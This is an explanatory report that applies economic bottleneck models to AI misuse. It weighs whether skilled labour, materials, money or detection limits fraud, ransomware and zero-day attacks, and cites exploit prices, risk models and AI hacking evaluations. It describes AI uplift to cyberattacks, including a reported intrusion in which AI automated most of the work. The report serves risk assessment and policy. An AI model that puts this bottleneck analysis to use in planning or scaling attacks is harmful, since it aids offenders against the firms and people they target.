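# Which harms are limited by scarce skilled labour, and which by materials, money, detection or social constraints

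## What it means for a harm to be limited by skilled labour

Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments can all use artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers, companies and officials have spent several years trying to work out how much difference this makes to the harm such groups do. Current AI systems write text and computer code, answer questions at an expert's level and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, all of which is labour in the economic sense. Fraud, network break-ins and chemical attacks take labour too, but the people behind them may also have to obtain materials, reach victims, collect money, find partners who keep quiet and stay out of prison. Whether AI makes a given harm much more common or much worse depends on which of these was scarce beforehand.

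Skilled labour is work that takes long training or rare ability, such as finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program. Routine labour is work that most people can learn in days or weeks. The binding constraint on a harm is the input whose increase would raise the amount of harm most, given the supply of the others. Skilled labour limits a harm when it is the binding constraint. A difficult harm can still be limited by something else. For example, if every banknote forger has the necessary craft but none can get the paper, training more forgers produces no more forged banknotes.

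### The inputs to a harm

In criminology, routine activities theory holds that a crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone guarding it (summarised in Open Oregon's textbook chapter *Opportunity Theories*). This list covers victims and detection but assumes the offender has the necessary abilities and supplies. For serious harms, a longer list that includes them is more useful.

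| Input | What it covers | What AI can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour | Research, planning, programming, expert troubleshooting | A large and growing share of what happens on a screen; little that needs trained hands |
| Routine labour | Writing messages, translating, searching, answering replies | Nearly all of the screen work |
| Materials | Chemicals, equipment, premises, computers | Advice about them |
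| Money and payment channels | Starting funds, and a way to receive proceeds that nobody can reverse | Very little directly |
| Access to victims or audiences | Accounts, contacts, followers, a foothold in an organisation | The messages, but not a genuine account with a history |
| Accomplices | People who lend a bank account, carry goods or share the risk | A replacement for partners who did screen work |
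| Freedom from detection | The chance of escaping notice, identification and arrest | Some help with disguise, and help for investigators too |

Anderljung and Hazell's *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) bases its analysis on this division. It describes a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor acquires capabilities and carries out the misuse, the harm reaches people by some route, and society responds. At the start of the chain, the actor usually has to combine an AI capability with something else. A design for a new toxin is dangerous only if somebody can also make and distribute the substance, and the paper notes that much of the export control connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals rather than knowledge of their toxicity. An influence campaign with AI-written posts needs accounts that look authentic, which platforms could make scarcer with identity checks or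 a small fee. At least one AI developer reasons similarly about its own products. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer's policy of weighing an actor's "access to computers, restricted materials, or lab facilities" as well as cost.

The inputs AI supplies are not fully separate from those it doesn't, because offenders can use labour to obtain other inputs. With plenty of persuasive writing, an offender can recruit accomplices, and with plenty of programming labour, an offender can earn the starting funds. But this takes time and exposes the offender to more people who might talk.

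### When the scarcest input decides

Inputs are complementary when a harm needs all of them together, so that more of one cannot make up for the lack of another. Economists write the extreme case like this:

H = min(L/a, M/b, …)

H is the number of harmful acts, L is the hours of skilled labour available, and a is the hours each act takes. M is the stock of materials, and b is the amount each act uses. The dots stand for the remaining inputs. Suppose an offender has 100 hours of skilled labour and 6 units of material, and each act takes 10 hours and 2 units. The labour is enough for ten acts but the material is enough for only three, so H is 3. An AI system that multiplied the labour by ten would leave H at 3, whereas doubling the material would raise it to 6.

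If the same offender has 40 units of material, enough for twenty acts, labour is the binding constraint and AI does make a difference. But a tenfold increase in labour only raises H from 10 to 20, because the material then runs out. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* relies on the same property to explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. When inputs are complementary, a problem at any one point in a chain of production can cut output substantially.

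Few harms require a fixed amount of skilled labour. A swindler who writes clumsy messages can send more of them, and many inputs can be bought. If an offender can buy everything at a steady price, the limit is their budget, and the effect of cheaper labour depends on labour's share of the cost. Suppose an attempt costs 100, of which 80 is labour, and labour becomes ten times cheaper. The attempt now costs 8 + 20 = 28, so the same budget pays for about 3.6 times as many attempts, not ten times as many. Even if labour were free, the remaining cost of 20 would limit the increase to five times. If labour had been only 20 of the original 100, making it ten times cheaper would have reduced the total only to 82.

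All of this assumes that the other inputs can be bought. If a restricted material is unavailable at any price, saving money on labour does not help obtain it, and the rigid formula is the better guide.

### When every step has to work

Many harms are sequences in which one failure spoils the whole. The economist Michael Kremer described production of this kind after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one sort, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, defines a worker's skill, q, as the share of a product's full value that one can expect to survive when that worker does the task. In the simplest reading it is the chance of doing the task properly. Leaving aside capital and the size of the firm, expected output is proportional to the product of all the q's:

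P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If an offender has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of five steps, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1 per cent. Making one step certain only doubles that, to 6.25 per cent, and making two certain raises it to 12.5 per cent. Four steps must be certain for the overall chance to reach 50 per cent.

Making a step certain multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/q, where q is the step's original chance of working. Fixing the weakest step therefore gives the largest proportional gain, which is tenfold for a step that works a tenth of the time. The absolute gain depends on the other steps. Fixing a step that works half the time raises overall success from 33 to 66 per cent if the other four each work 90 per cent of the time, but only from 3 to 6 per cent if they also work half the time. Kremer proves the general version, that better colleagues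 raise the value of extra skill in any one job, and uses it to explain why firms put good workers together. For crime, it implies that help with a single step adds most to the success of groups already competent at the rest, and little to that of a beginner who is bad at everything.

Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, since two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one. This is why the table lists skilled and routine labour on separate lines. The assumption fails where an offender can try many times with little effort or risk and see at once which attempts worked. For example, a thousand mediocre attempts at a piece of code may include one that runs. The assumption holds better for bank transfers, because repeated mediocre attempts mostly alert the bank.

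Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this multiplication to real kinds of attack. They estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Where either of two techniques would do, they combine the chances as A + B − AB, so two independent options at 50 per cent give the step a 75 per cent chance of success. One of their nine models covers ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, used by an established criminal group against small and medium-sized firms. For attacks without AI, they put the five less certain technical steps at 60, 50, 70, 65 and 80 per cent, and the share of victims who pay at about 30 per cent. The product is 3.3 per cent. If all five technical steps were certain to succeed, it would rise ninefold to 30 per cent. The inputs are estimates drawn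 from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, but with any plausible numbers, victims' willingness to pay would still limit the gain from better technical skill.

Calculating the effect of improving one step while holding the others fixed can understate the gain. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, note that a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time to do the others well. In the five-step example, suppose that AI perfects one step and the freed hours raise the success rate of the other four from 50 to 60 per cent. Overall success rises to 13 per cent, about four times the starting figure, whereas it would only double if the other steps stayed at 50 per cent. Gans and Goldfarb also find that partial automation can raise the earnings of people who do the remaining tasks. In crime, this would mean better terms for whoever controls the input that AI cannot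 supply. They advise economists to study where the bottlenecks are rather than the average share of tasks that a machine could do, and this advice also applies to misuse.

### Why capable people mostly do not offend

Someone with the means to commit a crime must also choose to do it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats that choice like any other economic decision: a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the gain from the offence (in money or satisfaction), p the chance of conviction and f the punishment expressed in money, the expected benefit is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U measures how much the person values each outcome. A higher p or f reduces offending, and so does a better wage in lawful work. Skilled people therefore have more to lose, because they give up a higher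 wage for the time they spend on crime and, as Becker observes, prison generally costs them more in lost earnings. Skill is scarce among offenders partly because few people have it and partly because those who do have better options. AI can weaken the second limit by making the skill available without a skilled person having to agree. How strongly real offenders respond to p and f is an empirical question.

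### Attempts, success and severity

More labour can increase harm by raising the number of attempts, the success rate of each attempt, or the severity of the worst outcome the offender can achieve. Murray and colleagues use nearly the same division for cyberattacks, which they call volume, efficacy and target uplift, where target uplift is the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. Across their nine models, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. That result deserves only modest weight, because a language model playing various security experts produced most of the estimates, and Murray and colleagues themselves advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The nine human experts they consulted about the ransomware case disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the size of the damage, than about the chances of success, partly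 because a probability cannot exceed one.

The number of attempts matters most when failure has few consequences. An offender with a 3.1 per cent chance of success per attempt who can try a hundred times has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If every failure carries a one-in-five risk of arrest, an equally skilled offender has only about a 14 per cent chance of succeeding before being caught. Several of the ransomware experts doubted that gangs would use spare capacity for many more attacks, because each attack attracts attention. Others replied that the technical work takes up most of a gang's time and that AI could cut it drastically.

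The hours people can work also limit the volume of attacks, but this limit is weakening. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, cites an AI developer's November 2025 account of an intruder who automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work and used people only for critical decisions. If human time were the only limit on such an intruder, the same hours would allow five to ten times as many intrusions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that if attacks are fully automated, their volume may come to depend on the AI's capabilities rather than the number of attackers.

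Severity works differently, because skill can act as a threshold. People below a certain level of ability cannot carry out some acts, however often they try. The total harm from fraud comes from very many small losses, so it depends mostly on the number of attempts and the success rate. For weapons that could kill thousands, a slight rise in the chance of the worst case may matter more than everything else.

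### A lone person, a gang and a state

What limits a harm depends as much on who attempts it as on the type of harm. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) grades potential attackers on six attributes: skill with AI itself, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. An actor can rank high on one attribute and low on another. In Zhang's example, a small extremist cell might have little money or equipment but considerable knowledge and patience.

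A lone person has to do every step adequately, and few people can. Cheap expertise across many subjects therefore helps someone working alone a great deal, until the plan requires materials, money or another person. A gang can divide the work according to its members' strengths and hire people with the skills it lacks. Its problems are more often about trust and getting paid. According to the ransomware discussion, the hardest barrier to joining an established operation is being accepted by it, and one gang had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. A state employs trained specialists, owns laboratories and shields its agents from arrest at home. Beginner-level help adds almost nothing to what a state can already do, but a system that matches its best specialists could matter a great deal, because even a large agency has few of them.

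Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with an AI system than with the means they already had, so it depends on the actor's starting point. The same system might raise a novice's chance of success from 1 to 5 per cent and a professional's from 60 to 62 per cent, and could accurately be described as a fivefold improvement or as hardly any. Zhang criticises AI developers for often not stating which attacker they assume when they test for dangerous abilities, with the result that two companies that appear to measure the same risk are using different baselines.

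### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Skill includes both explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words, diagrams or code and pass on. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people gain by practice and by working with others. Zhang divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could explain but haven't, such as the unrecorded habits of a particular workshop. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to ride a bicycle. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and newcomers learn it only by taking part.

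The distinction matters because AI systems learn largely from recorded material. They will probably supply explicit knowledge first, then weak tacit knowledge as more of it is written down, and the rest with more difficulty. Zhang cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that identifies tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes and distinguishes true experts from people who know advanced theory but have no practical weapons experience. In tests that OpenAI published in August 2025, the best models came within five percentage points of its estimate of expert performance on biological questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. But written questions can test only know-how that someone has managed to write down, and a person who has read the right answer still has to carry it out in the lab. The gap between knowing the answer and carrying it out is narrower in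 software, because an AI system can run its own code, see it fail and try again within seconds.

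## How to tell which constraint is holding a harm back

Economists face a similar problem when a poor country fails to grow. The country may lack schools, roads, credit and honest courts, and its government can deal with only a few of these. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, advise the government to look for the constraint whose easing would raise growth most and start there. With some changes, the same method works for finding which scarce input limits the harm from a crime and whether AI supplies that input.

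### Growth diagnostics

Hausmann and colleagues write the benefit of slightly easing a constraint j as a direct gain, λⱼ, adjusted for side effects on the economy's other problems. These side effects are hard to predict and can be harmful. For instance, cutting the tariff on an imported part may leave a country worse off if it draws more resources into a protected industry that uses the part. Hausmann and colleagues therefore recommend easing the constraint with the largest λ, because its direct gain is most likely to outweigh any side effects.

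The most obvious obstacle does not always have the largest λ. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but cutting the tax will hardly matter if firms have nothing worth investing in. Similarly, unknown flaws in widely used software are hard to find, but a supply of them would do little for a gang that already uses stolen passwords to break into as many networks as it can handle.

The search for the limiting constraint follows a decision tree. An economy may grow slowly because investment yields little, because investors cannot keep the returns, or because finance costs too much. Similarly, a crime may be limited because offenders lack the skills and tools to make it profitable, because they lose the proceeds to banks, police or dishonest partners, or because they lack the money to start. AI mainly helps offenders with skills and tools.

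A low level of something does not prove that it is the constraint, as Brazil and El Salvador show. Both countries saved little and had poorly educated workforces. In Brazil, real overnight interest rates were above 30 per cent in 1998 and the wage premium for education was close to the highest in Latin America, so savings and perhaps schooling were scarce relative to demand. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 countries in the region and a below-average premium for education. When Salvadorans abroad sent home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost as much and investment did not rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that El Salvador lacked profitable things to invest in.

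Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, adapt the method to skills. Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010 without a matching rise in incomes. They distinguish a shortage of skills from cases where the skills exist but firms can't access them, or where hiring is too costly or risky. All three can occur in crime, and the last two are probably more common. Most countries have plenty of able programmers, but nearly all of them have lawful jobs, and a gang that advertises for one may hire an informer. The number of skilled people in a population is therefore a poor guide to how much skill criminals can obtain.

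### Four tests

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the approach into a working procedure. The four tests that Santos and Hani apply to skills come from this procedure, and each can be restated for crime.

**Is the input's price high?** If an input is holding output back, people should be willing to pay a lot for more of it. The offender in the earlier example has 100 hours of labour and 6 units of material, and each act takes 10 hours and 2 units. Suppose each act brings in $1,000. Two more units of material would allow one more act, so the offender would pay up to $500 for each unit and nothing for an extra hour of labour. If the offender had 40 units of material instead, an extra hour would be worth up to $100 and extra material would be worth nothing. Economists call the value of one more unit of an input its shadow price, and they estimate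 it where no market price exists.

For crime, the relevant data are wages in criminal job adverts, the prices of exploits (code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control) and the cut that money mules keep for passing stolen funds through their bank accounts. Labour economists commonly estimate the pay premium for education by relating the logarithm of pay to years of schooling and experience. Researchers could do the same with criminal adverts, using the skill requested in place of schooling. They would need to compare the result with lawful pay, because part of any criminal premium compensates for the risk of prison. According to *Crime is boring*, cybercrime has become an industry in which poorly paid contractors do the tedious work of maintaining its infrastructure. Their low pay suggests that this kind of routine labour was not the main shortage, although specialists may still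 have been scarce.

**Does output change when the supply of an input changes?** Ghana expanded schooling faster than Thailand after 1970, but its income per head stagnated while Thailand's grew strongly. A lack of schooling was therefore probably not what held Ghana back. Thailand's growth is weaker evidence, because Japanese companies were moving factories and know-how there during the same years.

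The supply of an input to crime changes when police seize servers or arrest a developer, when somebody leaks a criminal tool, when a government restricts a chemical, or when a company releases a more capable AI system. Takedowns are the best documented of these changes, but they are easy to misread. An input is a binding constraint if more of it would raise harm, and a takedown shows only what happens when there is less. If the offender with 100 hours and 40 units of material loses 20 units, nothing changes, because the remaining 20 still cover the ten acts that 100 hours allow. If the offender loses 30, output falls by half, even though extra material would not have raised it. A fall in crime after a takedown therefore shows that criminals needed the input and could not replace it quickly. Leaks and sudden price falls are better tests of whether criminals were short of an input beforehand,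 because they make it easier to get.

**Do people go to great lengths to get round the shortage?** During the boom of the 2000s, firms in Panama were short of local specialists and hired foreigners, whom they were paying 47 per cent more than comparable Panamanians by 2010. Effort alone can mislead, however. In Ecuador, 74 per cent of firms trained their workers, one of the highest shares in the world, but fewer than 5 per cent named a poorly educated workforce as a major obstacle.

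Posts on criminal forums, which Hughes, Collier and Thomas have studied for signs of AI use, can show what offenders want help with. Workarounds such as training recruits, bribing insiders and renting tools can also be evidence that skill is scarce, but the better they work, the less the shortage matters. The trade in ready-made criminal services suggests that many offenders once lacked technical skill, but also that they can now buy much of what they lacked. Changes of method are ambiguous too. Murray and colleagues mention a ransomware group that used to both steal and lock victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. The group may have been saving technical labour, or it may have found that victims with good backups no longer paid to have files unlocked.

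When an input is scarce, those who need little of it tend to do better than those who need a lot. Camels do well in deserts and hippos do not, because water is scarce. South Africa's exports come disproportionately from industries that use a lot of machinery and relatively little skilled labour, which suggests that skill is scarce there. If skill were holding back cybercrime, simple frauds and attacks with rented tools should be common, technically difficult attacks should be rare, and the groups that survive longest should be those that need few experts.

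The same pattern would appear if most victims were so poorly protected that nobody needed an expert. The price test can separate the two explanations, because gangs will bid up the price of expertise if it is scarce and useful, but few will buy it if they don't need it. A diagnosis is persuasive when several of the tests support it.

### From start-up to saturation

These tests describe a crime at one moment, but the constraint can change as the crime grows. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and follows a crime through six stages, developed using a series of case studies. The examples in the table are illustrations.

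| Stage | What to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What infrastructure makes the crime possible | A payment system whose transfers nobody can reverse |
| Barriers to entry | What a newcomer must have | Technical skill, starting funds, an introduction |
| Pathways to scale | How a small operation becomes a large one | Automation, hired staff, rented tools |
| Bottlenecks | What slows the expansion | Too few bank accounts to receive the money |
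| Competition | How rivals and defenders respond | Better security, arrests, rivals after the same victims |
| Saturation | What eventually stops the growth | Too few remaining victims worth attacking |

Skill may matter a great deal when a crime is new, but much less once somebody has automated it. AI that lowers the barriers to entry will increase the number of gangs, but it will not increase total harm much if the crime is already close to saturation.

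Money also limits criminal firms more than lawful ones. In a summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers note that a gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. Cheap AI labour could therefore be worth more to a young gang than to a lawful start-up, because it saves cash that the gang cannot borrow.

### Costing the stages of an attack

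In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for bottlenecks within a single attack. They started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff. From these and databases of past incidents, they chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malicious software, flooding a service with traffic, and attacks through zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them). They favoured types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

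A standard model divides a cyberattack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (staying in contact with the compromised machines) and actions on objectives, such as stealing data. Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage software and the WannaCry ransomware. They estimated the working days and expenses a typical Google expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

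Weaponisation was the most expensive stage, averaging 36 per cent of the cost, and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases. Reconnaissance was second, averaging 19 per cent, and was a bottleneck in seven cases. Actions on objectives averaged 18 per cent, but only 11 per cent without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, which was far more expensive than the other cases. The other four stages averaged less than 10 per cent each.

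These shares put a rough ceiling on what AI could save. If weaponisation became free, an attack would cost 64 per cent of what it did, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance became free as well, it would pay for about 2.2 times as many. The shares also help interpret test scores. An early-2025 Google model, much weaker than today's systems, solved 11 of 50 hacking exercises, including 30 per cent of those on developing malicious software and about 6 per cent of those on exploiting flaws. Progress on malicious software reduces the total cost more than progress on exploiting flaws, because weaponisation is the larger expense.

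The method has several weaknesses as a way of finding the binding constraint. An equal split across the seven stages would give each about 14 per cent of the cost, so a 10 per cent threshold can label an average stage a bottleneck. The experts estimated what the work would cost for people who already had the skill. For a gang with no such person, weaponisation could be impossible rather than expensive, in which case AI would help more than the cost share implies. The thirteen cases were chosen for their extreme impact, and several were state operations, so they are weak evidence about everyday crime. The stages end with the attacker's actions inside the network, so they leave out laundering the money, trusting accomplices and avoiding arrest.

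### Modelling the whole risk

The nine cyber risk models by Murray and colleagues, whose estimates for ransomware appeared earlier, cover more than the attack itself. They calculate the expected damage per year as

risk = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate each factor for attackers who get no real benefit from AI, and then again for attackers with full access to a system of a given ability. They calculate volume uplift, the growth in the number of attacks, as

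volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor, with AI) ÷ (actors × attempts per actor, without AI)

Suppose 100 groups each make 5 attempts a year, and AI raises this to 150 groups making 8 each. Attempts rise from 500 to 1,200 a year, a volume uplift of 2.4. If the chance of success also doubles and the damage per success stays the same, expected damage is 4.8 times as high.

The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state stealing secrets. The others are data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen access, traffic floods, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. Murray and colleagues connected the scenarios to AI using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Experts judged how each factor would change if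 an AI system could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

This took a lot of expert time. The ransomware model for small companies alone required 50 estimates from each expert, followed by a discussion and a second round. Only nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part, so experts simulated by a language model supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. However, their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

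With the best AI of October 2025, modelled risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder these attackers, but part of the fall came from their giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed some extreme outcomes and lowered the average. Estimated risk was significantly higher still with AI that could solve every benchmark task. There was no clear sign in the models that AI would let ransomware gangs move from small victims to large ones.

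The result of seven in nine is less informative than it looks, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they already expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Those scenarios are therefore little help in finding harms that AI leaves unchanged. Rodriguez and colleagues introduced a similar bias by favouring attacks likely to benefit from AI.

The formula also cannot identify a binding constraint. Doubling any factor doubles the risk, whatever the others are, so extra attacks always add risk in the formula, even if nobody can launder the proceeds. A limit like that can enter only through the experts' estimates of how much each factor would change. The simulated estimates sometimes reflected such limits. Attempts per actor was never the factor that changed most, and the reasons given included the danger of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure. These reasons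 are more useful than the totals for finding constraints.

### Weak data and shifting constraints

All these methods depend on records of crime that are incomplete and often biased. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime, however ordinary, is reported as a sophisticated attack, and blame the incentives of those involved. A company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the intruder was brilliant, and a security firm sells more protection if attackers seem formidable. Collier and Clayton argue that this habit has distorted both criminology and security policy. It also makes skill seem a more important constraint than it is. This bias is hard to avoid because vendors supply much of the available data, including some of the figures used in the models of Murray and colleagues.

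Missing cases can bias the records in the opposite direction. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they notice. If skilled intruders escape notice more often than clumsy ones, the records will understate how much skilled crime there is. Failures are missing too, since criminals mostly publicise their successes. Without a count of failures, nobody can calculate a success rate. Ten known break-ins could be the result of twenty attempts or two thousand. Nobody knows whether these gaps outweigh the exaggeration, so analysts cannot assume that the two errors cancel out.

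Tests of AI systems provide much cleaner data but cover less. A benchmark measures whether a system can do a task, but harm also depends on whether somebody uses it, against whom, and whether they get paid. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they estimated even the parts of an attack that rely on deception from scores on technical tasks. They also left out most of how defenders might respond, because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI sooner. A controlled trial comparing people working with and without AI would measure uplift more directly, but researchers can hardly run one on a real spy agency attacking real targets.

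A correct diagnosis can go out of date. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis interrupted the growth in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues argue that growth had made other weaknesses, such as poor institutions, more damaging, until they could become the binding constraint. Crime can also change quickly. Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments fluctuate wildly from year to year and that risk models will need constant revision as criminals, defenders and police adapt to one another.

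Estimating the second-scarcest input is useful too, not just the scarcest. If skilled labour is the scarcest, the second-scarcest input determines how much AI labour alone can increase the harm.

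## Finding unknown flaws in software

Finding zero-days depends almost entirely on skilled labour. It takes no restricted materials or accomplices, and little equipment beyond a computer. A researcher can search a copy of a program at home, without accessing anyone else's network or risking arrest. If a scarcity of experts limits any serious harm, it should limit attacks that depend on unknown flaws, and AI's effects should be visible early in those attacks.

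### What the work involves

Every large program contains mistakes, and most of them only annoy its users. A few let an outsider make the program do something its developers meant to forbid, such as showing one customer's files to another. To find one of these, a researcher has to work out what the developers assumed would always be true and notice a case where it isn't. Some older tools help by feeding a program millions of odd inputs and recording when it crashes, and others scan the code for patterns that often cause trouble. But these tools flag many faults that nobody could exploit, and they miss mistakes that cause no crash.

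Writing an exploit is a separate job from finding the flaw. The exploit has to take control of a machine reliably, on computers its author has never seen and despite defences designed to prevent it. Modern phones and browsers have several layers of protection, so an attacker may need to combine three or more flaws. If an attack needs three exploits and each works 80 per cent of the time, the whole attack works only about half the time. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-days, put the median time to write a working exploit at 22 days.

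Learning to find unknown flaws takes a long time. Much of the skill is tacit, such as a sense of where to look in a million lines of code. Weeks of searching can produce nothing, and people who are good at it can earn high salaries legally. But running a candidate exploit shows whether it works, so an AI system can make up for some missing skill with thousands of quick attempts.

### What buyers pay

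Brokers buy exploits and resell them, usually to government agencies and their contractors, according to 9to5Mac. Some brokers publish what they will pay, which makes the price test unusually easy to apply. *Jailbreaks wanted* (Hackett, 2015) reported a $1 million offer for an iPhone exploit. Two months later the broker Zerodium published a full price list, which *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Paganini, 2015) called one of the most comprehensive views yet of a secretive market.

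| Target | Buyer | Top published offer |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million |
| Android phone, before 2024 | Zerodium | $2.5 million |
| Phones, 2023 | Operation Zero (Russia) | $20 million |
| iPhone, 2024 | Crowdfense (United Arab Emirates) | $7 million |
| iPhone, 2025 | Apple, in order to fix the flaw | $2 million |
| Company firewall, 2023 | Operation Zero | $200,000 |
| Word processor, 2023 | Operation Zero | $150,000 |

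The top price for an iPhone exploit, excluding Operation Zero's exceptional offer, rose sevenfold in nine years, or about 24 per cent a year. We would expect such a rise if the skill were scarce and buyers badly wanted more of it.

These figures are advertised maximums, however, and brokers have reasons to publicise high ones. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive said that its rivals probably paid more than their outdated lists suggested. Better phone defences have also made each exploit harder to produce, so prices could rise even if the number of experts stayed the same. Buyers are also paying partly for secrecy. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, brokers do not tell the software's maker about the flaw, so the buyer can go on using it. Makers generally pay less than brokers. Google's rewards for all the flaws reported to it in 2025 came to about $17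 million, less than Operation Zero's top offer for a single exploit. Apple's $2 million, discussed on Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025), is high for a maker.

The lower rows of the table matter more for crime. Paganini reports that Operation Zero offered up to $200,000 each for flaws in two brands of firewall, a hundredth of its top price for a phone flaw. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* describes a similar gap in an archived Chinese price list. Spies who want to follow a particular person need access to that person's phone, but a gang that wants to extort a company can get in through a firewall, and the largest gangs could have afforded a firewall flaw. CPO Magazine cites a warning from the US National Security Agency that some Russia-based ransomware groups were rich enough to buy zero-days.

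### Who uses zero-days

Google's threat analysts count the flaws that attackers used before a fix was publicly available. The figures in the table come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). The last two columns include probable as well as confirmed links.

| Year | Zero-days used in attacks | Linked to Chinese state espionage | Linked to groups seeking money |
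|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 12 | 10 |
| 2024 | 78 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 90 | at least 10 | 9 |

In 2025, for the first time, Google linked more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. These companies sell spyware and the exploits that install it, mostly to governments. A government without experts can therefore pay for the skill. Some governments that have experts also work hard to get more flaws. Chinese-linked intruders broke into technology companies and may have taken source code and internal documents, which Charrier and colleagues think they could use to find further flaws. Separate Chinese groups also appear to share exploits more than they used to. By the workaround test, unknown flaws were scarce and valuable to spies.

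Criminal gangs used few zero-days. Only two of the nine linked to money-seeking groups in 2025 reportedly led to ransomware. The group FIN11 or its associates used zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025. FIN11 has been the main user of the CL0P extortion brand. If the richest gangs could afford firewall exploits and mostly did without them, a shortage of zero-days probably did not limit their income. Most intruders could get in through known weaknesses.

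The counts have large gaps. SecurityWeek's *Google* article on the same figures notes that fewer than half of the 2025 zero-days had been linked to anyone, so the gangs' share could be well above nine in ninety. Google can count only attacks someone noticed, and many firewalls and routers cannot run software that detects intruders. Later discoveries also change the totals. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives earlier Google counts of 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024, both slightly lower than today's. A chain of three flaws also counts as three zero-days, even if one attacker used it against one phone.

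### What AI can now find

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, less than a tenth of a day's pay at the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed for Google's experts.

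The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured a similar change in general hacking skill. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. The length of the tasks models could finish alone, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

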